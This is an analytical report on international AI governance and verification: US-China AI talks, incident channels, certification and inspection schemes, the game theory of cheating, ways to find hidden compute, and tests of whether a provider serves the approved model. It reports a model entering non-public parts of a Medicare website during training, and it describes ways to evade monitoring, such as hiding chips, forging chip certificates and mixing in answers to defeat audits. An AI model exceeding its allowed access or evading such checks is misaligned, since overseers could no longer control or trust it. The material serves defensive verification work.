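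Neither is binding, so there is no compliance to verify. Supporters hope that an agreed account of the facts will make later rules easier to negotiate, as happened with climate change, where an expert panel's first report appeared two years before the 1992 climate convention. But climate scientists work largely from measurements they can make themselves, whereas much of the evidence on a deployed model is on its developer's servers, and the UN panel cannot demand it.

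China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, also disagree about the UN's role in governing AI. China's foreign ministry spokesman wants the UN to be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) adds in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI either.

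### Autonomous weapons

The Council of Europe treaty and the UN bodies both leave out military AI. For 13 years, states have met in Geneva to discuss one kind of military AI, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text.

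Governments have not yet decided whether that text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus, so either country can block a result. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accepted it.

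Governments frustrated with the Geneva talks could negotiate elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That produced a strong ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it. All three take part in the Geneva talks, where each can weaken the text.

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has no inspectorate, and inspectors would struggle to verify human control by examining the weapons themselves. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step. Inspectors would need records of individual decisions, which armed forces are especially unwilling to share.

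### The United States and China: from May to September 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks would be the first under the Trump administration. The Biden administration held one round in Geneva in 2024.

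The talks opened in September. China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. Stan writes that the United States proposed an alert system there for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Trade officials meet often and have the presidents' attention, which helps keep AI on the agenda, but they do not command the cyber units and armed forces that would have to respond to an alert.

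Xi's state visit to Washington later that month led the two governments to establish a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

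The United States and China issued no joint text on their AI arrangements. Each government described them in its own words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts. They are similar on the dialogue and the channel but differ on what would follow.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders chose | "AI" |
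| Next round of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Agenda for that round | Testing models before release; keeping human judgment in command | Risks and benefits, with no specific topics |
| Incident channel | Direct and prompt notice of serious incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Military decisions, after the November summit | No major operation without a human involved | No mention; AI should always be under human control |

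### Shenzhen and the missing November round

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

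A rule for any decision would cover a drone choosing between two trucks, while a rule for major operations would leave that choice to the drone as long as a person had launched the campaign. The word "involved" is also weak, because it would cover an officer who approves a machine's list of 200 targets in ten minutes, which is too little time to consider each one properly.

China's official account of the meeting, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), does not confirm either version. It reports Xi's call for the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but does not mention military decisions. By contrast, both governments announced the agreement Xi and President Biden reached in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen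 understanding is broader, but it rests on one American official's description. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is doubtful that the November round of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised exchange. But the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, and Bessent's published remarks after the summit describe neither a separate session nor an exchange of testing methods. Neither government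 has attributed any result to a November round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel would need

The channel currently has no staff, no definition of an incident and no procedure for what happens after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. His example of crisis communication was the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow.

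A case from June 2026 shows how hard it is to set the threshold. During internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a website that reports Australian Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under the American proposal, this would probably not count as an incident because it did not threaten either country's national security. If the same model had entered the scheduling system of a Chinese port, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours, before it decided whether to retaliate.

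The US government would have to know about the incident before it could send that warning. California's incident rule normally gives developers days rather than hours to report, and the reports go to a state office rather than the White House. A channel between governments therefore needs a faster domestic reporting rule, and someone on duty who can understand the report and has permission to pass it on.

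The receiving government then has to decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had attacked the port deliberately could also use the channel to call the attack an accident. Evidence such as the model's logs and proof that the sender had shut the model down would make the warning more convincing, but sharing the logs might reveal what the model can do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that is not sensitive. That would at least let officials practise before an emergency.

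A well-equipped channel still fails if nobody answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If both sides agreed to acknowledge an alert within, say, an hour, neither would have to reveal any secrets, and each could see immediately whether the other had complied.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

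Researchers have proposed more ambitious institutions. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, set out a scheme they call jurisdictional certification. It has four steps:

1. Member states create an international AI organisation, which sets minimum standards for how a country must oversee civilian AI.
2. Its auditors examine each country's laws and regulator. They do not license individual companies or models.
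3. A country that meets the standards receives a certificate, and its own regulator goes on supervising its developers.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States does its own assessments using the organization's standards. In 2021 American regulators downgraded Mexico's rating, which barred Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States until Mexico regained the rating in 2023. The restriction gave Mexico a strong reason to fix its regulator while allowing existing flights to continue.

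Membership would be attractive to a country with few AI developers of its own, because it would have little to supervise and would keep its access to the members' markets. A member that cheated, for instance by letting a favoured company skip its tests, would risk that access for its whole economy, a far heavier loss than anything in the existing agreements. Auditors could often spot a regulator that has no staff or never penalises anyone, but they would be less likely to notice one quiet exception made by a competent regulator.

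The scheme would be hard to apply to the countries that matter most. If the United States stayed out, members would have to refuse goods made with the help of American models, which their own industries use every day. The ban would hurt members so badly that Washington could reasonably expect them not to impose it. Customs officers would also struggle to find out which model a manufacturer had used to design a car or write its software, particularly if an engineer had run an open-weight model on a private computer. Members would have to defend the ban under world trade rules, which allow exceptions for health and security but not disguised protectionism.

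Milder penalties modeled on the Mexican case look more credible. Members could bar new hosted AI services from an uncertified country while still allowing existing ones and ordinary goods. They can identify and block a hosted service, but not downloaded weights.

Withholding chips is a weaker threat against China than it was. The United States already refuses to sell China its most advanced chips because of the rivalry between them, regardless of how well China supervises AI. Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best that Chinese buyers could get with a licence, and that they had ordered few because China is building its own. The Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again that week. A threat to cut off chips can encourage compliance only if a country that complies gets the chips, and no American official has offered that.

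### An inspectorate on the nuclear model

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the most capable AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This body would inspect systems and require audits, and it could restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. Unlike the organisation Trager proposed, it would examine AI systems as well as national regulators.

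States without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations by counting the material, installing seals and cameras, and looking for signs of undeclared work. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. In return for accepting inspections, these states were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

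A similar bargain for AI might offer countries access to frontier models or chips if they open their data centres to inspectors. Many middle-sized countries could find that worthwhile. However, the nuclear treaty does not require comprehensive inspections of the five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. If an AI inspectorate exempted the same states, it would inspect the countries least likely to deploy a dangerous new model.

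The United States and China can each veto Security Council action against themselves, so the penalty either would face if caught violating an agreement would be whatever the other chose to impose. Smaller states face sanctions, but these are not always enough. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Model weights are also much harder to control than uranium, which takes large plants to enrich and leaves physical traces. Inspectors would have to watch chips instead, using methods that protect trade secrets and military work. If those methods proved reliable, an inspectorate could look for undeclared copies of a model, which the other designs cannot do. A rival might accept intrusive inspection for that benefit, but only if it feared the other side's hidden systems more than it valued its own secrecy.

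### Recognising one another's tests

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts test results from approved bodies in the other. The EU and the United States agreed to this in 1998 for products such as telecommunications equipment, so that an American laboratory could certify a device against European rules. Article 39 of the EU AI Act also allows for mutual recognition, by letting assessors in a country that has an agreement with the EU do the work of European notified bodies.

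Mutual recognition of certificates needs no new world organisation and saves companies the cost of repeating tests, so countries with similar laws and large mutual trade would be the most willing to join. National AI institutes have already run some joint tests, which is useful practice. Mutual recognition is harder for general-purpose models, because there is little to recognise until the EU or the United States requires a certificate before launch.

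A member that cheated would lose relatively little. Its partners would stop accepting its certificates, and its companies would have to get their systems tested abroad. It could gain more than it lost, because an easy test might attract developers who want a quick route into every member's market. All the members would then be relying on the least strict tests in the group.

Before the US Food and Drug Administration accepted European inspections of medicine factories, it assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately, finishing in 2019. Two willing partners can thus certify each other's regulators, much as Trager and colleagues propose for the world. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could begin certifying each other's AI regulators this way without waiting for the United States or China.

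China is unlikely to fit into that group soon, because a European regulator has little use for China's tests of political content. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did call in October for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, as Asia Times (2026) reports. If those partnerships grew into a rival certification scheme, a country that failed one group's audit could apply to the other, and losing a certificate would do it much less harm.

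## The theory of verification between rivals

No agreement between governments so far lets one check another's AI systems. Game theory helps explain why rivals promise each other so little without such checks, and gives a rough measure of how good the checks would have to be before rivals could safely promise more.

### Why rivals refuse restraint they cannot check

Suppose two states each have a powerful model that has failed a safety test, and each must decide whether to deploy it without seeing what the other does. Each gets a benefit of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both deploy. If only one deploys, it gains a lead worth 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by deploying whatever its rival chooses, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival deploys. Both therefore deploy and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. *Verification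 for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses this problem, the prisoner's dilemma, to explain why states can miss agreements that both of them want.

Verification affects the decision to deploy if the two states expect to face that decision repeatedly. A state that secretly deploys gains an extra 1 per round until its rival finds out and deploys too. After that, it gets 2 less per round than if both had continued to hold back. If discovery takes one round, the cheating state is worse off by the end of the next. If discovery takes ten rounds, it stays ahead for almost five more, which a government facing an election might accept. Slow checks therefore deter much less than quick ones, even if they always detect cheating eventually.

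All this assumes that both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race. A government that expects to win may prefer to race, and then no inspection scheme will persuade it to sign. President Trump's reluctance to add guardrails looks like such a preference.

### When cheating pays

Let G be what a party gains from a violation that nobody detects, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the probability that they do. Compared with keeping the rule, a violation brings on average

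(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + L).

If the gain from an undetected violation equals the loss from being caught, inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, they have to catch more than 90%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) applies the same rule to hidden data centres.

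The larger the penalty, the smaller the share of violations that must be caught to deter them. Suppose the Toronto company with €10 billion in revenue could earn an extra €50 million by skipping a required safeguard. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to catch about 98% of such violations to make compliance worthwhile. The EU's maximum fine for this company is €300 million, so catching about 14% would be enough. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to L in both places. Countries have no schedule of fines for violations by one another, so each government has to guess how strongly the other would react.

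The formula also assumes that a cheat loses the whole gain on discovery. Often it would not. A state that used a forbidden model to find thousands of flaws in a rival's software would still have the list after inspectors shut the model down. If the cheat keeps a share k of the gain, the condition becomes

p > G / (G + L − kG).

When the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors must catch half of violations to deter cheating, or two thirds if the cheat keeps half the gain after being caught. Once the gain that the cheat keeps is worth as much as the penalty, even certain detection does not deter.

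### How many requests to check

Suppose a provider declares that it serves only an approved model, but an unapproved one answers a share f of the requests. An inspector picks n recorded requests at random and checks each, for instance by re-running it on the approved model. When the unapproved model produced the answer, the check notices with probability t. A single check thus catches a violation with probability ft, and all n checks miss with probability (1 − ft)ⁿ. The chance of at least one catch is

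1 − (1 − ft)ⁿ.

With f = 1%, t = 0.9 and n = 500, this comes to about 99%. The inspector needs only 500 checks whether the provider answers a million requests or a billion. Smaller violations take more checks to find. If the unapproved model answers one request in a thousand, 500 checks catch it only 36% of the time, and the inspector needs about 5,100 to reach 99%.

If each check also has a 0.1% chance of flagging an honest answer, an entirely honest provider will average 0.5 false alarms over 500 checks and have a 39% chance of at least one. The inspector can reduce the risk of a false accusation by waiting for more flags.

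| Flags needed for an accusation | Chance of accusing an honest provider | Chance of accusing one that cheats on 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 88% |

Waiting for three flags before accusing a provider seems the best choice here. An 88% chance of detection still deters any provider whose gain from cheating undetected is less than about seven times its loss from being caught, and far fewer honest providers face an accusation.

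These figures hold only if the provider cannot tell in advance which requests the inspector will pick. Otherwise it could use the approved model only for those requests. Harack and colleagues suggest that the provider make a cryptographic commitment to every exchange. This is a short string, computed from the exchange, that reveals nothing about its contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. The inspector would choose the sample only after receiving the commitments.

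The calculation applies only to declared machines. If the provider runs the unapproved model in another building and records nothing, f is zero in the sample and no number of checks will find a violation.

### Why every copy has to be known

This gap matters more for rules on deployment than for rules on training. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for months, so a data centre can show that it did no forbidden training by accounting for most of its chips' time. The small remainder would not be enough to train a model, but it may be enough to run a finished one, and Harack and colleagues warn that even modest use could help someone design a biological or cyber weapon. To enforce a rule on how people use a model, a government therefore has to know about nearly every running copy and what it does.

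*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes one of the more promising ideas for policing training. It would limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still send and receive text, but could not exchange data fast enough to take part in a large training run. Inspectors would not need to see any code. The limit is meant to leave ordinary inference alone, so it cannot help with a rule on deployment.

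For deployment, Scher and Thiergart would instead use strong security to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely. If no copy can leave, inspectors know where all of the model's inference happens. This cannot work if the developer has published the weights, and it fails if someone steals them.

Even inspectors who can see all the inference may struggle to judge whether it follows the rules. Harack and colleagues point out that the same request to find flaws in a program can be legitimate from a security tester and a violation from a criminal. In such cases inspectors need to know who the user is, which means collecting more private information than checking a training run would require.

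### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of verifying large-scale AI, which they call layers. Three rely on equipment and three on people.

Security features built into AI chips allow the closest monitoring. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which can sign certificates recording which model produced which answers. But the chips belong to the inspected party, and a state that breaks their security could forge the certificates. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Engineers usually cannot repair such flaws in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chipmakers would have to add simpler, dedicated security circuits, and somebody would have to find a way to confirm that a finished chip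 matches its published design, because examining the whole structure of an advanced chip currently destroys it.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts then compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Both sides can examine the device beforehand, and it does not need to be as fast or complex as an AI chip. But a tap on the cables between servers captures only part of the traffic. To capture all of it, engineers would have to redesign proprietary parts that sit next to the chips or share a package with them. Analysts also cannot read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the keys. The taps and the software to analyse their data both need development.

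Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as a chip's power draw. Inspectors can use them to estimate how much computation the chips did in total, and re-run samples of the declared work to check that it was genuine. If the chips used much more power than the declared work needs, the declaration is incomplete. But if the estimate for a data centre with 10,000 chips is uncertain by 5%, the operator could hide the work of 500 chips, which is enough to run many copies of a model. The operator might also invent plausible records for work that never happened. This approach still needs good models of how much power each kind of work should take, tests for faked records, and possibly a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

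Whistleblower programmes rely on large projects involving many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues outline, employees could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in person, so that the employer could not easily silence them. States could set this up quickly. It would fail if the violator used a small, loyal and closely watched team, and such teams become easier to assemble as AI does more of the engineering. Rewards might help, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that people may see them as payment for betraying their country.

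In interviews, staff may unintentionally reveal a violation, for example when two engineers describe the same month differently. But their government can coach them, or keep anyone who saw a violation away from the inspectors. Better lie detectors would strengthen interviews, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists research into them as an option. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this research because governments could easily abuse the technology. The main remaining task is to agree on a list of permitted questions narrow enough to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement.

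National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent. They can recruit sources, intercept messages, break into networks, and watch for unusual chip rentals or hiring. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations through such intelligence. But revealing evidence may also reveal how an agency obtained it, so a government can know about a violation and be unable to prove it to others. Countries with weak agencies have to trust those with strong ones. The agencies already exist, though they would need people who understand AI projects.

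Several layers of verification can work well together even if each is mediocre alone. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, together they would have an 87.5% chance of catching it. In practice the failures probably are related, since a government that can intimidate its engineers can also tamper with its chips. But Baker and colleagues note that tampering takes people, who may talk. They expect that violators could get around all the equipment-based layers until the technology improves substantially. For small deployments of a frontier model, they think only the chip features and network taps might work, because sensors are too imprecise and too few people are involved.

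### Finding undeclared computers

All the equipment-based layers start from known machines, so somebody also has to look for unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think verification would fail first in this search. They use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

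Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one analysis cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that classified satellite images recognised every facility above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling units as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the study looked at buildings nobody was trying to hide, and they cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state deliberately conceals them.

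A state could also divide its hidden chips among many ordinary buildings. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* considers clusters of 16 to 2,048 chips whose power use blends into that of a larger host, such as a factory. A cluster of 2,048 chips draws 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand sites in the United States use enough power for this to be less than a fifth of the total. Smaller clusters fit in more places, but the state then needs more of them, and inspectors need to find only one to expose the scheme.

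Suppose there are 1,000 suspect buildings. If 100 of them hold part of a secret training project, about 30 random inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With ten hidden sites it takes about 260 inspections, and with one it takes 950. Secret training needs many chips, and spreading them across more buildings makes it more likely that inspectors will find some. Running a stolen or undeclared model may take only a single room, which would be much harder to find this way.

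A state hiding a data center would be more likely to put it underground or in a disguised building on land than on the seabed, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). The paper examines whether a state could train a frontier model underwater on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. The main problem would be repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and nobody can reconnect a loose cable inside a sealed capsule. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables. The repair argument is weaker for deployment, because one copy of a model can fail without stopping the others.

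Because hidden buildings are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would track the chips instead. Inspectors would count existing chips, install cameras to check that none leave, and follow each new chip from the factory. This is plausible because the supply chain depends on a few companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Later chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay shows roughly how far away a chip is. But an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer from somewhere else.

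Tracking new chips does not find those already sold, but if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the stock of hidden chips cannot grow. That stock also loses value as newer chips overtake it. This approach works only while dangerous models need specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, but Harack and colleagues say the best of these are nearly as capable as AI chips.

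### Inspection and secrecy

Giving inspectors more access helps them verify compliance, but it also lets them learn secrets unrelated to compliance. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. With AI, an inspector who copied a model's weights would have stolen the product itself. Armed forces may also refuse to disclose where their chips are, since a declared location is a potential target.

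An inspector who walks through a data centre learns little that is sensitive. The inspector sees the layout, equipment and cabling, which is mostly what the visit is for. The sensitive information is in the models, the users' requests and the inspectors' test questions. The developer wants to protect the models and the requests. The inspectors want to protect the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

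The proposed solution is a small data centre that both sides trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected side controls the room and everything that leaves it. The developer brings in its model and records, and the inspectors bring in their tests. Only a short result comes out, perhaps a single "pass" or "fail", which is too little to contain a copy of the model. If human auditors need to investigate something odd, more information has to come out, which leaves the developer less protected.

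Checking in a separate building takes time, and a provider could break the rule for weeks before anyone ran the test. Inspectors could get results faster by running their tests on the provider's own machines while the model answers users, but this would slow the service and put the secret test questions on computers the provider controls. Harack and colleagues leave this choice to negotiators. Delay looks like the greater danger for a model that might help build a weapon, but an audit some weeks later is probably good enough for routine commercial rules.

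### How soon it could work

The Oxford and MIRI reports both conclude that governments could verify serious AI agreements. They differ mainly in what governments would have to accept in exchange.

| | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| What they assume | Training can be spread over many sites, methods improve fast, armed forces and spies use AI, and treaties may cover that use | Strong political will, governments deeply involved in AI projects, and well-funded states trying to cheat |
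| What is possible today | Joint projects with pooled resources; not rules on data centre computation | Physical inspections, if states grant access |
| What needs more time | Rules on data centre computation, within five years of serious effort | Most technical methods, after years of research; one monitoring device might take less than two |
| What remains hard | Detailed rules on AI weapons | Monitoring all inference; telling what chips are doing when the owner wants to hide it |

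Scher and Thiergart think that access can often substitute for technology. If no trustworthy sensor exists, a state can let inspectors into the building. That makes an early agreement possible, but it requires rivals to admit each other's inspectors before they have any reason to trust each other. Harack and colleagues look for methods that even an intelligence agency would accept, which would be easier to agree on politically but harder to build. They consider staff interviews and whistleblowing too unreliable to be the only means of verifying an agreement, whereas Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective.

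The engineering estimates are educated guesses about equipment that nobody has used on this scale. The Oxford report suggests that engineers might design and install monitoring devices outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, but it also lists many open questions about the cost and difficulty of one such scheme. The agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not fully independent of each other. Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

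### Nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents

All three reports draw on arms control, a comparison that holds best for declared objects. Before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the American and Soviet governments relied on satellites and other means of their own to monitor each other. Under the treaty, their inspectors visited each other's military sites, which are at least as sensitive as a commercial data centre. Both governments also accepted imperfect checks. Secretary of State George Shultz told the US Senate that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

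Chemical weapons are a closer match to AI in one respect, because the same plant can make pesticides or nerve agents, much as the same chips can run a harmless model or a forbidden one. States negotiated for decades before they agreed on a form of inspection. Inspectors now routinely visit commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets, and in 2023 they confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Civilian use and commercial secrecy therefore do not rule out inspection.

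Undeclared sites caused the worst failures. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while secret weapons work continued in other buildings there. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but the declaration was incomplete, and international investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. The treaty allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspect site at short notice. In the treaty's first 25 years no member did so, presumably because a false accusation is embarrassing and invites one in return.

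The comparison fails when inspectors must find out what a machine has been doing. A missile remains a missile between visits, and nerve agents leave traces that a laboratory can find years later. A data centre can switch from a forbidden model to a permitted one in minutes, and the only traces may be logs that its owner controls. Satellites could count missile silos, but they show only the size of a data centre. Harack and colleagues therefore think that remote monitoring, which was enough for the early nuclear treaties, cannot verify rules on AI.

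AI inspectors would have some advantages too. Cryptography lets a developer prove certain facts about a file without showing it. Nuclear inspection rules include physical versions of this, such as measuring a covered object from the outside, but Harack and colleagues think modern cryptography may make the problem easier for AI than it was in earlier arms control. Another advantage is that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while many countries have a chemical industry.

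States sometimes accept rules they cannot verify. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, partly because the great powers thought that such weapons had little military value and that secret violations would not seriously threaten them. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing. Governments that regard AI as decisive are unlikely to take the same risk.

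### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can point out that no treaty has ever seriously restrained a decisive military technology for which states had no substitute. Harack and colleagues concede that history can support this reading, and that even the Cold War's nuclear treaties limited the build-up only somewhat. They reply that new technologies have sometimes led governments to consider arrangements that were previously unthinkable. This reply is rather weak, because governments can consider an arrangement without accepting it. A better reply is that many deployment rules require much less than disarmament, since a state that agrees to test a model before release, or to keep it away from anonymous users, still has the model.

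The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that agreements are especially difficult for technologies with both civilian and military uses, because inspectors would have to see too much to tell the uses apart. Harack and colleagues reply that this work did not consider methods that check a computation without revealing it. Their reply is good in principle, but those methods have to withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat them, and so far engineers have tested them mostly under milder conditions.

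The most serious objection is that, as methods improve, a given ability needs fewer chips, which a violator could hide in more places. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep an ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest models until societies have prepared defences, for example by repairing the software flaws that a model can find. On this view, an agreement that held for three years could still be worthwhile, though it would be worth much less if nobody used that time to prepare defences.

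Verification could also do harm. A monitoring device might contain hidden spying equipment, and a system that can switch off a rival's chips could be used as a weapon. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown. Their threshold of thousands of chips would also protect universities, small companies and private users from intrusive inspection. Lowering it to catch dangerous models that run on a few dozen chips would put inspectors in many ordinary server rooms.

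## Experiments on proving which model is running

A regulator who has approved one version of a model needs to know that the public is getting that version. Researchers have tested four ways to check this. An outsider can compare a service's answers with those of the genuine model, an inspector who holds the weights can re-run recorded requests, the provider can supply a mathematical proof, or the chip can sign a statement about the software it has loaded.

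Most of these researchers were concerned with commercial cheating. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by serving a smaller or quantised model. Quantising means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and changes the answers only slightly. A government hiding a model without safeguards would have other motives and might pay extra to avoid detection, so the error rates in these tests are probably lower than they would be under an international agreement.

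### Comparing answers from outside

The least demanding check uses only what any customer has, the ability to send requests and read the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned it into a statistical test:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. The auditor sends each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings.
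3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two texts agree.
4. The program compares agreement within each set of answers with agreement between the two sets.

If A is the average agreement, the distance between the service and the trusted copy is

D = A(service, service) + A(copy, copy) − 2 × A(service, copy).

When both run the same model, D is close to zero. The auditor reports a difference if D is larger than chance would normally produce.

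In simulations with five models, a test comparing 250 answers from the original model with 250 from a quantised or watermarked version had a median 77% chance of detecting the change, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that marks a text as AI-written.) The test always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but detected a switch between two sizes of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

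Gao and colleagues then tried the test on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One company's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another developer's model, did. The test cannot show why the answers differ, because a software bug or undisclosed quantisation could produce the same result as a deliberate swap.

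A provider that expects an audit can defeat this kind of test fairly easily. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from an 8-bit version of a large Llama model with answers from the original. The test did no better than chance when the 8-bit version supplied only 20% of the answers. For smaller models, it detected fewer than one in five swaps even without mixing. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit versions, so its power seems to depend a good deal on the model and the set-up.

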